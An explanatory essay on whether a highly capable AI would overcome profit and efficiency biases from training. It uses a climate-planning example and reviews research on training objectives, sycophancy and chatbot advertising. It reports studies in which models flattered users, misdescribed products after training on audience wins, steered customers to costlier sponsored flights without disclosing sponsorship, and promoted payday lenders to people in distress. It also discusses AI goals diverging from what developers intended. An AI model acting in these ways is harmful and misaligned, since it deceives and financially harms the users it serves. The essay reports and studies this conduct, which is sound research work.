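# Would a Highly Capable AI Overcome the Profit and Efficiency Biases of Its Training and Pursue Solutions People Find Uncomfortable?

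## What does the question ask?

Companies train today's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems by repeatedly adjusting a program until it scores well on measures the company has chosen. Those measures tend to reflect what a business can sell and what a computer can count. The finished system may therefore have a profit bias, which is a tendency to favour answers that earn money for the business that developed or deploys it, or an efficiency bias, which is a tendency to favour what is fast, cheap or measurable over other things people value. AI alignment is the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and its researchers disagree about what would happen to such biases in a system much more intelligent than any human.

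Suppose a company has a planning system that outperforms every human planner. A government asks the system how a rich country could halve its greenhouse gas emissions in ten years, and it finds two plans that would work. The technology plan replaces power stations, cars and boilers with cleaner ones, without changing anyone's habits. The restriction plan rations driving and flying and limits the sale of meat. The company sells software for running electricity grids, so it would earn a lot from the technology plan and nothing from the restriction plan.

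The hope is that a system this intelligent would compare the plans on their merits and recommend the better one, whatever the company earned from it. If the restriction plan were better, the system would recommend that, even to a government that did not want to hear it. Large hopes for superhuman AI have gone mainstream, according to *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for the forthcoming book *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries*, which quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on AI one day "fixing the climate". The doubt is that the system would pick whichever plan best served the goals it already had, and that those goals came out of the company's training. More intelligence would only make it better at serving them. (The general form of this doubt is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.)

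Both plans have counterparts in official documents. *Scenarios*, by the French ecological transition agency ADEME, describes four ways France could reach carbon neutrality, meaning it would add no more greenhouse gas to the air than it takes out. One relies on imposed frugality, with measures that include bans and rationing by quota. Another relies on green technologies and leaves people living and travelling much as they do now.

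Britain's official path is mostly the technology plan, with a small part of the other. In *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2025), the Climate Change Committee, which advises the British government by law, proposed a path on which emissions would fall to less than half their 2023 level by about 2035, nearly the pace in the example. Electrification supplies 60% of the cuts by 2040. Lower demand supplies 22%, which covers home insulation and less waste as well as less meat and less flying. Households contribute about a third of all the cuts in 2040. Which?, in *What the latest carbon budget means for you and your finances*, puts diet and air travel at 6% each of the household share, so together they make up about 4% of all the cuts. Even so, the target was contentious. Holder reports in *'A decisive moment': MPs back new 2040 climate target* that MPs approved it over Conservative and Reform UK opposition.

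### How developers train a language model

The planning system is imaginary. The most similar existing systems are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Developers start with random weights, run an enormous amount of text through the model, and after each prediction adjust the weights slightly to make the actual next word more likely. A model at this stage will continue whichever text it is given, whether a climate report or a conspiracy theory.

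The model learns to behave like an assistant only afterwards, in post-training. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, divides post-training into three kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, which mostly teaches it form. Preference tuning teaches it taste. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they like better. Typically, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores the answers, for example by running a test on code the model has written or checking whether its answer to a sum matches the known one.

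That last kind has become the usual way to get models to reason, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), and developers have since extended it with rubrics, which are scoring sheets that give marks for preferences and style as well as correctness. A company could train the planning system with a rubric that gives marks for accurate emissions figures, low cost, and whether past clients bought the plan.

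*Hybrid-LoRA* (2026), a paper on cheaper training methods, gives the standard formula for what this kind of training tries to achieve:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

Here *x* is a problem from a collection 𝒟, *y* is the answer the model writes, π_θ is the model with weights θ, and *r(x, y)* is the answer's score. Training looks for the weights that earn the highest average score. In one common method, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and training then makes those that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

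The score *r* is the training objective, meaning what the training process scores and reinforces. It comes from the raters' choices and the checking program, which are outside the model. The formula covers only how the model's answers score on the problems in the collection, not what the model ends up pursuing. The score can also fail to capture what the developers wanted. Verma describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while the model's accuracy fell.

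An assigned goal is one given to the model in instructions after training, such as halving emissions in ten years. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves another goal. If the planning system requests traffic data, getting that data is almost certainly an instrumental goal. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) point out in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that some instrumental goals would help with nearly any final goal, such as acquiring resources and ensuring that one's future self keeps the same goals.

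Present-day language models have trained values, meaning only stable preferences that a model shows after training regardless of its instructions. Most experiments measure these preferences. Whether the models also have final goals in any strict sense is debatable.

In the example, the training objective, the assigned goal and the AI's final goal could all differ. The training objective rewarded plans that clients bought. The assigned goal is to halve emissions. The final goal might be to halve emissions, to please the client, to produce plans that look thorough, or some mixture that has no name. The AI could have scored well in training with any of these final goals.

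### What "overcoming its training" could mean

People who predict that an AI would overcome its training can mean at least three different things, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

The mildest is bias correction, in which a system drops a trained bias because it conflicts with the system's other trained values. Suppose training left the planning system with a habit of ranking plans higher when they use the company's grid software, and also with a strong disposition to compare options honestly. If the system can detect the habit, its honesty gives it a reason to correct for it. A doctor might do the same after noticing that she keeps prescribing a drug made by the firm that paid for her last three conferences. This kind of correction doesn't go beyond training, since one product of training overrules another. It therefore depends on the system's existing values, and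 if none of them conflicted with the grid-software habit, the system would have no reason to correct it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of their book on the dangers of superhuman AI. They argue that an AI will fix what it sees as flaws, by its own current idea of a flaw.

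Goal replacement is a more radical change, in which the system reflects on its final goals and gives them up. It might conclude that earning money for the company is not worth pursuing for its own sake and pursue human welfare instead. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* gives one reason to expect this, citing the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that human-like intelligence requires a high degree of autonomy. An autonomous system can choose its own goals, much as people override the ones evolution gave them. The draft also warns that such a system could choose goals that are bad for people. Everitt and colleagues instead expect a highly intelligent system to use its intelligence to achieve its goals, not to conclude that they are pointless.

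Even if an AI does replace its goals, it could end up more biased toward efficiency than before. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that starts with something like human curiosity, decides on reflection that it would rather not have it, and replaces it with a more efficient calculation of what information is worth.

The remaining possibility is that the system acts on a goal that training produced but the developers did not intend. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, on If Anyone Builds It. An AI trained to paint a barn red may end up liking smooth arm movements, bright colours, or approving looks from the owner. Any of these preferences gets the barn painted, but they lead to different behaviour once the AI is somewhere else, or is clever enough to get bright colours and approving looks by other means. They compare this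 to evolution, which "trained" humans to reproduce, though most people are not eager to donate to sperm and egg banks.

Suppose the same thing happened in the planning system. The raters tended to prefer plans that looked bold, and training left the system with a tendency to recommend drastic measures. When asked about emissions, it recommends the restriction plan, even though that plan would hurt the company that made it. It does this because of its training, though newspapers report that it has risen above corporate interests.

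A single recommendation looks the same in all three cases, but more observations could distinguish them. A system that corrects its biases should also correct a bias towards restriction when someone points it out. A system with a taste for drastic measures should propose them even where they are clearly excessive, such as closing a library when a town asks how to lower the building's heating bill. A system whose goals have been replaced should pursue one thing before it reflects and something else afterwards.

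### Two claims that come apart

The question in the title combines two predictions. The first is that a highly capable AI would shed the biases it got from training, and the second is that it would then favour solutions people find uncomfortable. People tend to treat these as one prediction, probably because in the familiar version the profitable solution is also the comfortable one. In the emissions example, that is true only because the company sells grid software. If it instead sold the system that tracks everyone's driving ration, a profit-biased planner would push the restriction plan regardless of the public's comfort.

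An efficiency bias could easily lead an AI to recommend solutions people find uncomfortable. Banning short flights takes a law and a few months, whereas replacing power stations takes years of construction. An AI planner that measures tonnes of carbon saved per pound spent, and ignores harms such as people missing funerals, may well recommend the ban. So a system can recommend something very uncomfortable without having overcome any of its biases.

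The reverse can happen too, and the planning system might choose the technology plan because it has no bias. If it did not favour the company at all and aimed only at what is good for the people affected, it would have to count the fact that they like driving to see their parents and like warm kitchens. If it got its values through value learning, inferring what people value from evidence instead of starting from a fixed goal, that evidence would include hundreds of millions of car journeys.

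How much weight comfort deserves depends on what the word means. It can mean convenience, such as ease, habit or the taste of a particular dinner. It can also mean welfare, such as health, money, warmth and company. And sometimes people who call a measure uncomfortable are objecting that it violates their rights by doing something that others may not do to them, even for a good end.

The restriction plan touches all of these. Someone who eats less beef loses some convenience but may gain in welfare, and the Climate Change Committee expects its path to improve health, partly through better diets and cleaner air. A patient in a village with no bus, whose driving ration runs out before her hospital appointment, suffers a much more serious loss. If the government enforces the ration by recording every journey, or exempts its own ministers, the complaint is about rights. The technology plan leaves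 habits alone, but it raises rights complaints too, because transmission lines have to cross people's farms.

Ordinary people readily draw distinctions of this kind. The Committee convened a citizens' panel, whose members saw heating and driving as necessities and flying as more of a luxury. They found higher prices more acceptable for flights, but preferred public spending to higher prices for heating and driving. They would not accept policies that penalise people who cannot afford to switch. Overriding their liking for cheap flights would be quite different from overriding their objection to such penalties, though an AI that did either could be described as "willing to make people uncomfortable".

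A painful plan can still be a bad one, so the discomfort of the restriction plan doesn't show that it is right. It could fail outright if voters repealed it after two years. There are real arguments for it, though. The frugal route needs no carbon capture and storage, which ADEME calls unproven and uncertain on a large scale. A planner who distrusts untested technology therefore has reason to prefer that route, while one who doesn't trust governments to ration fairly has reason to prefer the technology plan. All four of ADEME's routes reach carbon neutrality, and ADEME says they correspond to different societal choices, so we can't choose between them on emissions alone.

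## How do profit and efficiency biases get into an AI system?

Commercial biases can reach a language model by four routes: the texts it learns to predict, the people who rate its answers, further training on results such as sales or finished tasks, and the instructions of the business that deploys it. The first three change the model's weights, so they can change its trained values. Instructions don't change the weights and only give the model an assigned goal. Anyone trying to remove a bias needs to know its source, because a deployer can quickly delete an instruction, but a bias in the weights stays with the model in every conversation until someone trains it out.

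### The texts a model learns from

Before post-training, a model learns to continue text people have written, including a great deal written to sell things. To predict the next word on a hotel's website, it has to learn how hotels promote themselves. It also learns from guests' complaints. It can then write like a salesman or a dissatisfied customer, and the later stages of training mostly determine which it resembles as an assistant.

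An efficiency bias can also enter less visibly, through the text a model learns from. A typical planning report for a new bus station gives the cost in pounds and the time saved in minutes, but has only one sentence on what people will miss about the old station. A model that has learned from thousands of such reports will tend to write the next one in the same proportions, even though nobody rewarded it for doing so. It is hard to tell how much of this tendency survives post-training, because tests of a finished chatbot show the combined effects of all the training stages.

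### Ratings that reward pleasing answers

Raters in preference tuning can see whether an answer is clear, polite and in line with what they already think, but not whether the plan in it would work in ten years. If they favor agreement slightly too much on average, the model that predicts their choices learns the same preference, and the language model learns to agree with people because agreement scores well. The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. This can happen even if every rater is honest and nobody intends it.

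Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and the models that predict their ratings sometimes ranked a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it heavily flattered users. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

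Sycophancy is not quite the same as a profit bias, but a company has less reason to remove it than to fix arithmetic mistakes, because pleased customers renew their subscriptions. Sycophancy could also make a model soften its environmental advice about users' flying and beef eating.

A small calculation shows how a bias toward pleasing answers can determine the choice between two plans. Suppose a city asks the planning system how to clean up the air in its centre. The comfortable plan is to buy electric buses and place no restrictions on drivers, while the disruptive plan is to close the centre to cars. In training, the developers gave each plan marks out of ten for real benefit and for user satisfaction, then added them up. The marks here are invented.

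| Plan | Real benefit | User satisfaction | Total with equal weights | Total if satisfaction counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | 4 | 9 | 13 | 8.5 |
| Disruptive | 9 | 3 | 12 | 10.5 |

With equal weights, the comfortable plan wins by one point, although it does less than half as much good. If satisfaction counts half as much, the disruptive plan wins by two points. If satisfaction has weight *w*, the comfortable plan wins when 4 + 9*w* is greater than 9 + 3*w*, or when *w* is above five sixths.

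A more intelligent system would be better at finding the plan with the highest total score, which with equal weights is still the comfortable one. It might understand much better than the city does why the disruptive plan deserves its 9 for benefit, but it would still rank that plan second, because getting better at optimising the same score does not change the order of the plans.

A more intelligent system could think of new plans, though. It might propose closing only the streets around schools and making the buses free, which scores 8 for benefit and 7 for satisfaction and beats both earlier plans. Or it might propose a plan with a public consultation so appealing that everyone is happy, which scores 3.5 for benefit and 10 for satisfaction. That plan also beats the comfortable one, by half a point, even though it improves the air less.

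Changing the weight changes the order, but the developers choose the weight. If they halved it and the system began to recommend closing streets, the system would be following its new training objective rather than overcoming a bias. Real developers also have no reliable measure of a plan's actual benefit. Their raters can only judge how beneficial a plan looks, and a clever system can influence that judgment.

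### Training on sales, engagement and finished tasks

A company can also skip the raters and train a model on results, such as sales or how long people keep scrolling. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how this affects a model's honesty. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience by playing twenty characters, each of whom read two competing messages, wrote down some thoughts and picked one.

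In the simpler of their two training methods, the model learned to imitate whichever message most of the audience had picked. Training lowered this quantity:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log \pi_{\theta}(m_y \mid a)]$$

Here *a* is the source material, such as a product description, and *m_y* is the winning message. The quantity falls as the model becomes more likely to write winning messages, whether or not they are true. In the other method, the model also learned to predict the audience's thoughts.

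El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new items per task. They used GPT-4o to flag messages that misdescribed the product, spread false information or used "us versus them" populist rhetoric. The results for the method with the audience's thoughts were as follows.

| Task | Model | Wins against the original, in points above 50% | Behaviour flagged | Before training | After training |
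|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misdescribed product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misdescribed product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Populist rhetoric | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | False information | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | False information | 1.7% | 4.8% |

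One trained model described a watch case as "silicone," a material the product description never mentioned. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80. Both did this despite instructions to stay truthful.

These results are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is a rise from 2.3% to 2.6% in the table, and Llama's figure was the same before and after training in two of the check's three runs. After training, Qwen misdescribed products more often but sold hardly any more of them, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate.

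El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second artificial audience, whose members had traits such as age and income instead of life stories. Populism and misdescribed products rose again, by 19% and 18% of their starting levels on average. False information in the election statements did not rise on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

People also found the trained Llama more persuasive, preferring its product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. But this test measured only which description made people more likely to buy. Real customers can find out that the case isn't silicone and return it, so El and Zou accept that training on real customers' feedback might produce less dishonesty.

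The experiment is evidence that training a model to win an audience can make it somewhat more misleading, even when nobody asks for that. The change is in the weights, and it showed up on new products even though the model was told to be truthful, so it comes close to being a trained value. The experiment did not test whether a model that had learned to oversell watch cases would also oversell a climate plan.

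Developers can refuse to let customers train models in this way. OpenAI's service rejected the job when El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on campaign material. They report no comparable barrier for sales or social media.

Finished tasks, like sales, are an attractive training objective because a computer can count them. This is probably the main source of efficiency biases. If a company trains a scheduling system for home carers by rewarding it for the number of visits completed each day, the system will learn to book short visits. The time a client spends talking with the carer will appear in the data only as a delay. If the company later uses it to plan a hospital ward, the system may treat conversation there as a delay too.

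AI researchers measured success this way long before chatbots. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 100 highly cited papers from the late 2000s and late 2010s line by line. The qualities these papers most often claimed included performance, quantitative evidence and efficiency. Only 15% explained how the project met a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm. A study of older papers can't show that any current model has an efficiency bias, but it does make it less surprising that training scores tend to reward whatever is quick to measure.

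### The deployer's instructions

A business that builds a chatbot on someone else's model normally writes a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message and the user doesn't see. In the prompt, the business can explicitly make profit a goal, as researchers have done in simulated trading, or only hint at it.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models from seven families. The prompt made each model a booking assistant for a travel site that earned commission from certain airlines, and encouraged but did not require it to favour them. When a customer asked for a flight, the model could recommend a cheap one or a comparable one on a sponsoring airline at nearly twice the price. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in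 28%.

The models recommended the expensive option 64% of the time to customers who sounded rich and 49% of the time to customers who sounded poor. When the models reasoned before answering, the rate rose by about 17 percentage points for rich customers and fell by 9 for poor customers, though the second result varied so much that the true effect could be zero. Reasoning made the models differentiate more by apparent wealth, but it did not make them set aside the commercial aim. Larger models treated customers better than smaller ones in the Claude, Gemini and GPT families and worse in the other four families.

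The models left out information, but the researchers found no false statements about prices or flight times. In another test, models often brought up a sponsor's flight even though the customer had already chosen an airline. On average, they didn't disclose the sponsorship in 65% of those cases. Claude 4.5 Opus, one of the models least inclined to recommend the expensive flight, almost never disclosed it.

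In the most worrying test, a customer in serious financial trouble asked for advice. The system prompt encouraged the model to promote payday lenders, which make short-term, very expensive loans, when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Claude 4.5 Opus recommended them in at most 1% of trials, while every other model in this test did so in at least 60%.

Were the models trying to make money for the travel site? To find out what they responded to, Wu and colleagues varied the customer's wealth and the site's commission, and fitted this formula to the choices:

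$$P(\text{sponsored}) = \sigma\!\left(\alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_n - c_s}{w} + \gamma\, r\, c_s\right)$$

The ordinary flight's price is *c_n*, the sponsored flight's price is *c_s*, the customer's wealth is *w*, and the site keeps a share *r* of the price. The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model with a high α favors the sponsor whatever the circumstances, a high β gives more weight to the expense to the customer, and a high γ gives more weight to the commission. Most models had a strong general leaning, and they adjusted to the customer's wealth more consistently than to the commission.

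*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and got a clearer result. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by only a few percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. A customer with $500 couldn't have paid for the sponsored flight, but even between $5,000 and $200,000 the rate rose by about 20 points. If the model had been weighing the site's profit against the customer's expense, the size of the commission should have made more difference. GPT-3.5 seems to have followed the suggestion to favour sponsors without trying to increase the site's profit. It is an old model, though, and a newer one might take the size of the commission into account.

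In May 2026, the same researchers reran the flight test on ten models whose weights anyone can download, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, the only two they retested from the original 23. The ten recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in 53.0%. When the researchers added a sentence to the customer's message asking for a neutral table of all the flights, followed by the cheapest acceptable one, the rates fell to 1.0% for the ten and zero for the OpenAI models.

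The paper's title credits the table, but the customer's request also told the models what to choose. A request for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, with no table, worked almost as well, lowering the rates to 2.4% and 6.5%. The size of the original effect is also less certain than the decimals suggest. Maier and colleagues used other language models to classify the replies, and on the same 1,000 replies, one counted 47% as sponsored recommendations and another 71%. The drop after the customer's request was about the same whichever model classified the replies.

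For the flights, the bias towards the sponsor came mostly from the assigned goal, and a customer who knew what to type could cancel it. Payday loans are a harder case. The ten downloadable models promoted lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in 200 of 200. These counts came from a simple word search, which could have counted a warning against payday loans as promotion. The researchers checked 30 replies by hand and concluded that this was rare, but 30 is a small sample. They tested the customer's short request only on flights, and they doubt that a similar request would help a borrower, because a person who urgently needs money is in no position to shop around.

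The loans also show that a model's trained values affect whether it pursues a goal given in a prompt. All the models got the same kind of prompt, but one almost never followed its suggestion, while others nearly always did. That difference must come from training. A company could also train a model by rewarding it for favoring sponsors, a possibility Wu and colleagues mention but did not test. The bias would then be in the weights, and the customer's sentence might no longer be enough to counteract it.

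### How far chatbot advertising has gone

Chatbot advertising was an experiment at the start of 2026 and a large business by autumn. OpenAI put ads into ChatGPT in February. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that they were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion at the end of August. By 21 October they had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The ads appear only on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan, as Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026) notes. OpenAI has also begun testing chatbots that businesses sponsor. In *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, Southern (2026) counted four changes to the company's ad rules between March and August.

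Google has been testing ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, since May 2025. In late October 2026 it announced them for ten more countries. In the United States it also started placing them under follow-up questions, as Sood (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*. Google promises to label the ads clearly. It has a strong motive to continue, because AI Mode has been earning less than ordinary search. According to Business Today's *Google's Search growth slips to 12%*, the company also plans to put sponsored recommendations inside its AI-written answers.

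OpenAI maintains that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. According to AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*, a language model that OpenAI calls the orchestrator runs separately from the part of ChatGPT that writes the answers. It summarises the conversation and searches for suitable ads, assessing each ad's usefulness to the user before its value to the advertiser.

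If that description is accurate, the flight experiments don't apply to ChatGPT, because they had one model both give the advice and promote the sponsor. They are closer to a travel site's own chatbot, and perhaps to Google's planned recommendations. But the description comes from OpenAI, and outsiders would find it hard to check. The usual tests of a model's ability wouldn't help much. When *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) instructed chatbots to work ads into their answers, their scores on certain standard tests fell by only about 2%.

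Separating ads from answers also leaves other ways for profit to bias a chatbot. A company that sells ads earns more when people spend more time with its chatbot, which gives it a reason to train the chatbot to hold their attention. Asad Awan, who leads product and engineering for OpenAI's ads, told AdExchanger that the company does not use ads to keep people on ChatGPT for longer. That may well be true now, but the policy could change, and the incentive would still be there.

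### What distrust costs a company

Companies also lose money when people stop trusting their products. Wu and colleagues point out that a travel site that steers customers to bad flights may earn commissions at first but lose those customers later. In *Monetizing Intelligence*, Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) include this kind of loss in an economic model where ads bring in revenue but make the assistant less useful to users. Users who suspect the advice rely on it less, and those who worry about privacy leave out details the assistant needs. They cite a survey of 1,000 American users, 27% of whom said ads would make them less willing to let an assistant personalise its answers.

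In the model, ads can harm users, but they can also pay for service to people who would otherwise get nothing useful. Consumers as a group can do better under a moderate limit on advertising than under a ban or no limit.

Competitors can also take advantage of distrust. During the Super Bowl in February 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran commercials mocking the idea of chatbot ads. In one, a therapist interrupts a patient's session to promote a dating site. People downloaded Claude about 63,000 times a day in January and up to about 225,000 times a day by mid-February, according to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*. A funny commercial shown to that many viewers would probably have raised downloads whatever the joke was, so it is unclear how many of the new users were avoiding ads. OpenAI at least says it values trust. Its head of monetisation, Benji Shomair,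 ranks user trust first, value to users second and value to advertisers last.

This pressure only works on things that users notice. A customer can't object to an airline paying for its place in the answer if she never learns of it, and the models that Wu and colleagues tested usually didn't disclose such payments. The pressure reduces sycophancy even less, since people tend to like and trust an adviser who agrees with them. A company could turn away every advertiser, care only about its users' trust, and still train a system that recommends the comfortable plan. In the city's case, user satisfaction alone was enough to put that plan first.

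## Do today's systems recommend solutions that people find uncomfortable?

That calculation used invented marks, but researchers have measured what real chatbots recommend about the environment. This is a useful test because the measures that cut pollution most can cost people money or require them to give up habits or holidays. The two most relevant studies at first appear to contradict each other. In one, chatbots avoided drastic proposals and suggested measures such as public education. In the other, most models gave greener answers than the German public did.

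### Open questions about environmental problems

Hamish van der Ven, who studies sustainable business at the University of British Columbia, and his students tested chatbots' proposals and published the results in *Environmental Research Letters* as *Does artificial intelligence bias perceptions of environmental challenges?* According to Anthropocene's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* (2025), the team wrote 14 prompts about how to define an environmental problem, the evidence for it, and its causes, consequences and possible solutions. Three researchers separately put the prompts to four chatbots for each of nine problems, including climate change, soil erosion and plastic in the sea, which produced 1,512 answers. The researchers then coded the answers for types of bias drawn from earlier studies and counted how often particular words appeared.

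The chatbots mostly proposed modest changes. Van der Ven told Anthropocene he was surprised by how much they recommended public awareness and education, which he says overwhelming evidence shows don't work. In UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, he writes that they also favoured wider use of sustainable technologies. They avoided suggesting that societies rethink endless economic growth, and the term "environmental justice" was missing from nearly all the answers.

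The researchers also asked the chatbots who causes each problem, who is most responsible for it, and whether they could give specific names. The chatbots held governments most responsible and businesses partly responsible, but largely overlooked investors and banks.

This pattern might reflect a profit bias, since companies built the chatbots, but the figures on blame are only word counts. The word "government" can appear in a sentence that blames ministers or in one that points out that only ministers can stop a factory from polluting a river. Advertisers can't have caused the pattern, because ChatGPT had no ads at the time, though Van der Ven worried about what ads would do and imagined an oil company sponsoring a chatbot's description of climate change. Another explanation, which the study did not test, is that the models may have learned the pattern from environmental reports, many of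 which are written for governments.

The team tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude Instant and Claude 2, which were current in 2023 but are now old. It chose an older and a newer model from each company to see whether bias was declining, and found the newer ones just as biased. But the models came out only months apart, so the comparison is weak evidence about models released three years later.

In a more recent, informal check, *Are AI Chatbots Biased on Climate?*, the climate group Earth Hero asked newer chatbots, including Gemini, Grok and Claude Sonnet, for the best solutions to climate change. They listed renewable energy, greater efficiency, electric transport, and carbon capture and storage. None directly addressed how to nearly halve emissions by 2030, which would be necessary to keep warming within 1.5 degrees. A few conversations can't establish much, but they suggest that the tendency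 has persisted. Carbon capture is a comfortable solution because it doesn't require people to change their habits, but relying on it is risky if ADEME's doubts about it are right.

### Closed questions about attitudes and household choices

In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) gave 31 models a questionnaire based on a German survey of environmental attitudes, which a representative sample of 2,552 adults had answered in 2024. The models received the questions in German and had to reply with a single number and no explanation.

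Seven of the statements measure concern, such as worry about the environment future generations will inherit. Another ten measure what the survey calls cognition, which is closer to outlook than to knowledge because they cover opinions, such as whether everyone should accept a lower standard of living for the sake of the environment. Averaging the answers gives each person or model a score from 0 to 10 for concern and another for outlook.

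Nineteen of the 31 models scored above the German average on both, and four scored below it on both. The two Grok models were among the six lowest. The difference from the public was not enormous, though. Twenty-two models were within one standard deviation of the German results, a range that covers about 68% of the population. So a typical model answered like a fairly green German, of whom there are millions. (A model that picks "agree" for a statement about being worried has only picked an answer. The score is no evidence that it worries.)

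The researchers also asked the models for advice on how many cars to own, how many flights to take in a year, how many grams of meat to eat in a week, and whether to heat with a heat pump. They then calculated how much carbon dioxide a person would save by following the advice. Every model's advice would reduce emissions, by amounts ranging from less than 1 tonne a year to about 5. Advice from Gemini, Qwen and GPT models would save the most, at 4 to 5 tonnes, while both Grok models were in the lowest third.

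These totals show that some models will advise an individual to make large emissions cuts, but not how much discomfort the cuts involve. Switching to a green electricity tariff doesn't change daily life, whereas giving up flights could mean no longer visiting a sister in Canada. Two models' recommendations could save the same number of tonnes but cause very different amounts of discomfort. The savings also depend on how the person lives now. As Kunkel and colleagues point out, an electric car saves nothing for someone who already cycles everywhere.

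The questions about the price of carbon come closer to testing whether models soften their advice. The researchers asked each model what emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide costs society and, separately, what it should cost. Most answers were between 50 and 200 euros. The German Environment Agency, where two of the paper's authors work, puts the climate damage at 300 euros. Eleven models gave answers of up to about 100 euros, roughly what companies already pay in the European Union's carbon market, where the average price in 2025 was 73.43 euros.

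Models also tended to recommend a price below their own estimate of the damage. If a model estimated the damage at 180 euros and recommended charging 120, others would bear a third of it. The gap could reflect a reluctance to recommend something unpopular, or a reasonable allowance for poor households that can't yet replace a gas boiler. Kunkel and colleagues suggest that the word "should" may bring in trade-offs of this second kind.

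The gap between the models and the agency is harder to interpret. The agency's figure of 300 euros depends on discounting harm by only 1% a year because it occurs in the future, and a higher rate would give a lower figure. The models' numbers are also unstable. In questions about preserving ecosystems, the same model's answer could change by orders of magnitude depending on whether the researchers asked about billions or trillions. The researchers warn against reading too much into this part of the study.

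Kunkel and colleagues found no systematic relation between a model's answers and its size, release year or country of origin. Larger models are usually more capable, so they should have given greener answers if intelligence by itself led models to uncomfortable conclusions. But Kunkel and colleagues had first excluded eight models, most of them small, that failed easy factual questions or changed their answers when the options came in a different order, so the comparison covers only models competent enough to take the survey.

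The green answers probably come from training as well. Kunkel and colleagues think post-training plays a large part, at least in the biggest commercial models. They note that several German models called Sauerkraut shared a Llama base but differed noticeably from one another, perhaps because their developers fine-tuned them differently. So a model that advises someone to stop flying may just be giving the kind of answer its developers rewarded.

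### How answers change with the person asking

The researchers then tested whether three of the models would change their answers for different people. They described six roles: a sustainability manager, a finance director, a campaigner for an environmental and social justice group, an economically liberal politician, a technology founder and a scientist. Sometimes the prompt gave the role to the user ("I am the CFO of a large corporation") and sometimes to the model ("You are the CFO..."). For each model they calculated the average distance between its ordinary scores and its scores with a role:

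$$d = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\sqrt{(A_i - A_0)^2 + (C_i - C_0)^2}$$

Here *A* is the concern score and *C* is the outlook score. The subscript 0 marks the scores without a role, and *i* runs through the six roles. A model whose scores didn't change when it was given a role would get zero.

| Model | Shift when the user has the role | Shift when the model has the role |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.93 | 1.68 |
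| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.63 | 2.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.74 | 1.28 |

The campaigner's role raised the scores and the liberal politician's role lowered them. One sentence about the user could shift Claude's score by almost two points, when the ordinary scores of all 31 models lay between 6 and 10. Switching to a quite different model would change the answers by about as much.

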